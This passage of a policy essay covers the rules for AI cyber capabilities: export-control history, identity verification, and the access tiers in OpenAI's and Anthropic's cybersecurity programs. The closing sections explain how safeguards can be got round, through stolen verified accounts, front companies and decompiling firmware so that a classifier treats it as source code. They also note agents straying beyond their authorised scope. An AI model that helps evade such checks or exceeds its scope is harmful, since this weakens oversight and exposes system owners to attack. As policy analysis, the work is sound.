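In May 2015, BIS proposed applying the rules in the United States. Exporters would have needed a license for every destination except Canada, and BIS would normally have refused licenses for products that included or supported zero-day exploits (exploits for flaws unknown to the manufacturer). BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, since its security staff discuss flaws with colleagues and outside researchers in many countries. Makers of testing tools pointed out that their products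 also deliver exploits, because realistic tests require them.

BIS withdrew the plan, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they made three main changes:

- They replaced "operation" and "communication" with the narrower phrase "command and control".
- They exempted tools that only deliver software updates with the authorization of the device's owner or operator.
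- They exempted technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident.

The exemption for disclosure depends on why the information is sent and who receives it. A researcher may send the details of a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, but the exemption doesn't cover selling the same details to a spyware company.

BIS issued a new American rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule's License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) lets people export most of the controlled items without applying for a license. The table simplifies the exception's conditions.

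| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country such as Iran or North Korea | No |
| A government body in a country of concern, such as China or Saudi Arabia | Generally no |
| A private company in China | Only for certain recipients, such as banks, insurers and hospitals, or for disclosure and incident response |
| A private company in Saudi Arabia, or almost anyone in an allied country | Yes |

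ACE also depends on end use. ACE doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. This test resembles the British one for suppliers, but "reason to know" is stricter because an exporter can fail it by ignoring warning signs.

Microsoft objected to the identity test because researchers would have to check whether the people they worked with had government ties before discussing a flaw with them. BIS kept the restriction. An exporter of a commercial product can usually investigate a customer before shipping, but a researcher warning others about an attack may have only an email address and a few hours to do the check.

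The history resembles that of copyright exemptions, which also began with types of work and later added users and uses. In both cases, officials kept the artifact test. Someone exporting a word processor never has to consider ACE, because the artifact test already excludes the product.

### What verification adds

Prosecutors can search a suspect's emails and advertisements for evidence of purpose. An AI company usually has only what the user types, so it verifies identity instead. Identity checks don't reveal a user's purpose, but users who lie about it have more to lose when the company knows who they are, and an attacker who wants to stay anonymous may not apply for access.

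The invented example from earlier shows how much this could help. A model received 1,050 requests to search binaries, 60 of them malicious. Suppose the company lifts its block for verified users, who make 40% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the malicious ones.

| Policy on binaries | Harm prevented, in average misuses | Legitimate requests blocked | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everyone | 60 | 990 | 16.5 |
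| Lift the block for verified users | 57 | 594 | 10.4 |
| The same, if the three verified misusers would have done half of the harm | 30 | 594 | 19.8 |

Verification improves the rule considerably if the misusers who get through are ordinary ones, but if they are the most dangerous, the rule can end up worse than blocking everyone. The most dangerous may well be the ones who get through, because a foreign intelligence service can set up a front company with real employees and certificates, while a teenager who wants to break into a neighbor's network probably can't. The example also leaves out the burden of applying, though one successful application covers many requests.

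### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began verifying security workers in February 2026 with a pilot described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the highest tiers a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The model could reverse engineer binaries, which let professionals look for malware and vulnerabilities in compiled software without its source code. OpenAI offered this as a benefit of verification three months before Anthropic blocked searches of binaries by default.

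OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and signs of trustworthiness as well as the model. The company said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria that it would increasingly automate. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then giving only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview.

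In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* used React2Shell, a flaw in the React framework, to demonstrate three levels of access. For unverified users, GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit but offered to make a scanner for vulnerable versions. For users with ordinary trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a local server.

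Binary reverse engineering moved between access tiers. The May announcement listed it among the tasks that ordinary trusted access made easier. A later OpenAI help page grouped it with offensive testing and recommended GPT-5.5-Cyber for it. The current page doesn't mention reverse engineering by name, although the lower tier covers malware analysis, which usually begins with a binary. A professional who planned around the May announcement could have found the task in a different tier a few weeks later.

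The present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August. Blue is for most defenders, and Red is for organizations that do advanced vulnerability research or offensive testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
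|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unverified | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the external system that screens requests, but the model itself kept refusing. For these requests, almost all of the difference came from a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so the figures are weak evidence about the malware analysis and code review that Blue is meant for.

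Since then OpenAI has added GPT-6 Cyber, which Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports went at first to a small number of approved customers. The current help page from OpenAI sets out who gets fewer refusals:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization has Red | Fewer refusals |
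| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can normally apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher who passes every check gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who never applied. This is cautious for a more capable model, but it falls short of the wide access for verified individuals that OpenAI described in April.

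### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic, by contrast, has widened access to its Mythos models, which it once reserved for a few dozen organizations. Since October its program has had three tiers, all of which include those models. The table is based on Anthropic's current help page.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking and ranking reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
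| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations with offensive security teams | Organizations that test such systems |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The page doesn't say which tier lifts the block on searching binaries for vulnerabilities. Defense Access, the lowest tier, is open to bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay to report flaws and who often have only the finished product, not the source code. This suggests that the tier permits at least some of these searches, but its list of activities covers the "triage and validation" of vulnerabilities and doesn't mention finding them.

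An individual applicant needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must provide its registration details and attest to security measures such as multi-factor login. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. A testing firm must show evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without this can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and provides a client reference or a redacted report or contract.

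Everyone in the program must normally let Anthropic keep their data to monitor for misuse, although organizations that are already exempt can stay exempt for internal work. Approval covers only an organization's own systems. A firm that tests clients' systems needs further approval, which has a target turnaround of about a week.

Of the four people with the router, the manufacturer would have the easiest time, because it is a registered business and can already search its own source code without verification. The hired tester's firm would need Red Team Access to write exploits and approval to work for clients. The owner could apply as an individual, but would have to describe their security work and may not have done any. The thief could also apply, but would have to identify themselves with a passport before the crime.

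### What verification costs

Even a quick two-day review can be too slow in an emergency, because an attacker can do a lot of damage to a company's network in that time. A security team therefore has to apply before it needs the model. A large bank will probably do this, but a small charity may not think to. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were still refusing many defenders' requests at high rates, so specialists aren't the only ones who need access.

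Judging users by purpose or identity requires them to give up some privacy. Willison (2026) noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that applicants to OpenAI's program had to send a photo of a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. Data retention may matter more to professionals, because their conversations can describe unrepaired flaws in their own or other people's products. A thief who broke into the AI company's records could learn about flaws in thousands of systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store this data in cloud systems they control, but that option isn't generally available yet.

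OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and rejects anyone under 18, although many security professionals began as teenagers. On its October page, which gave more reasons for refusal than the current one, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considered whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access. That worry is sensible, but it means a capable and honest researcher can be refused because of where they live.

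Cost and identity checks exclude other users. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidized access to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organizations. Hobbyists repairing an old television aren't on that list, and most would not go through identity checks for one evening's project.

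The companies require strong logins because a stolen verified account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace their API keys (passwords that programs use) every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting API keys from them. A physical login key stops someone abroad who has stolen a password, but not a verified employee who turns dishonest, which is presumably one reason for the background checks and user limits.

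Access under these programs depends on the company's judgment. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some Blue users' access because of a mistake in its verification process. It apologized, but they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's program can reapply after seven days, whereas a person accused under section 202c gets a trial and can appeal.

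### Saxe's case for open access with monitoring

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that AI companies should restrict much less and make their most capable cyber models widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He thinks defenders also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organization without it.

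Saxe adds that attackers will probably avoid a closed model whose owner watches for abuse and can block them. They can instead use open-weight models, which Saxe estimates are only a few months behind, and remove the safety training. Restricting closed models would then mainly affect defenders. Saxe also argues that the danger is overstated, since AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming how attackers work.

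The argument is strongest where open-weight models are nearly as good as the leading closed ones. In binary analysis, the gap depends on the size of the program. Some open-weight models do well on small programs, but the two that Spence and colleagues tested on larger programs solved almost none of them. An attacker analyzing a large program would have had good reason to prefer a leading closed model despite the monitoring.

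Monitoring also works better against attackers who use a model for a long time. A criminal who uses one for weeks to run attacks leaves a long record, and the company can cut off the account partway through. Monitoring does little against a thief who needs only one answer about a router and can open another account if the company doesn't verify its users.

In their published reasoning, the companies focus mainly on timing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities become widespread. Anthropic gives a similar reason for Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations find and fix flaws before comparable models reached the public or malicious actors. Anthropic's other answer is to give more people the finished patches instead of direct access to the model.

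Saxe and the companies agree that defenders should have the best tools, but disagree about how much attackers would gain if everyone had them at once. The Glasswing firms' results don't settle this, because they come from selected defenders using the model, and no one has released the same model to everyone without its safeguards. Saxe is probably right that a long restriction would achieve little, but a short one can still help if defenders use the time to install patches, which many organizations do slowly.

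Verifying and monitoring users doesn't fully address the risk of a model exceeding its instructions. A hired tester may have permission to attack one server, but their agent may move on to another. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, it acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and urged customers to have an automated reviewer check an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's newest model for this work as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

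### How the layers work together

Anthropic's current system combines most of these approaches. The file format sets the default permissions for anyone searching for vulnerabilities, and verified identity can loosen them. Anthropic then monitors what people do with their access. It keeps the conversations of people in the program and by default requires that humans be able to review what its automated systems flag. In every tier, it forbids certain activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Users can't gain permission by stating a harmless purpose.

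OpenAI's system has similar layers, but OpenAI has published no general distinction between source code and binaries. The system's default depends on the operation and the model's capability. Approval alone doesn't loosen the safeguards, because an administrator also has to enable Daybreak and the request has to use it. A company can therefore keep the looser safeguards away from employees who don't need them.

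Layers help most when an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others. Somebody who steals a verified account passes the identity check, but monitoring may detect that the account has started attacking unfamiliar systems. A dishonest employee is subject to the same monitoring, and the company also has their real name.

Converting a file to a permitted format can get around both identity verification and account monitoring. Suppose the thief decompiles the router's firmware and submits the result to Opus 5.5 from an ordinary account. If the classifier accepts it as source code, nobody asks the thief for identification. Later monitoring of the account would show only a request to find flaws in source code, which thousands of developers make every day. Verification can reduce the harm that a format rule does to honest professionals, but it adds no protection against misuse that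 never triggers the rule.
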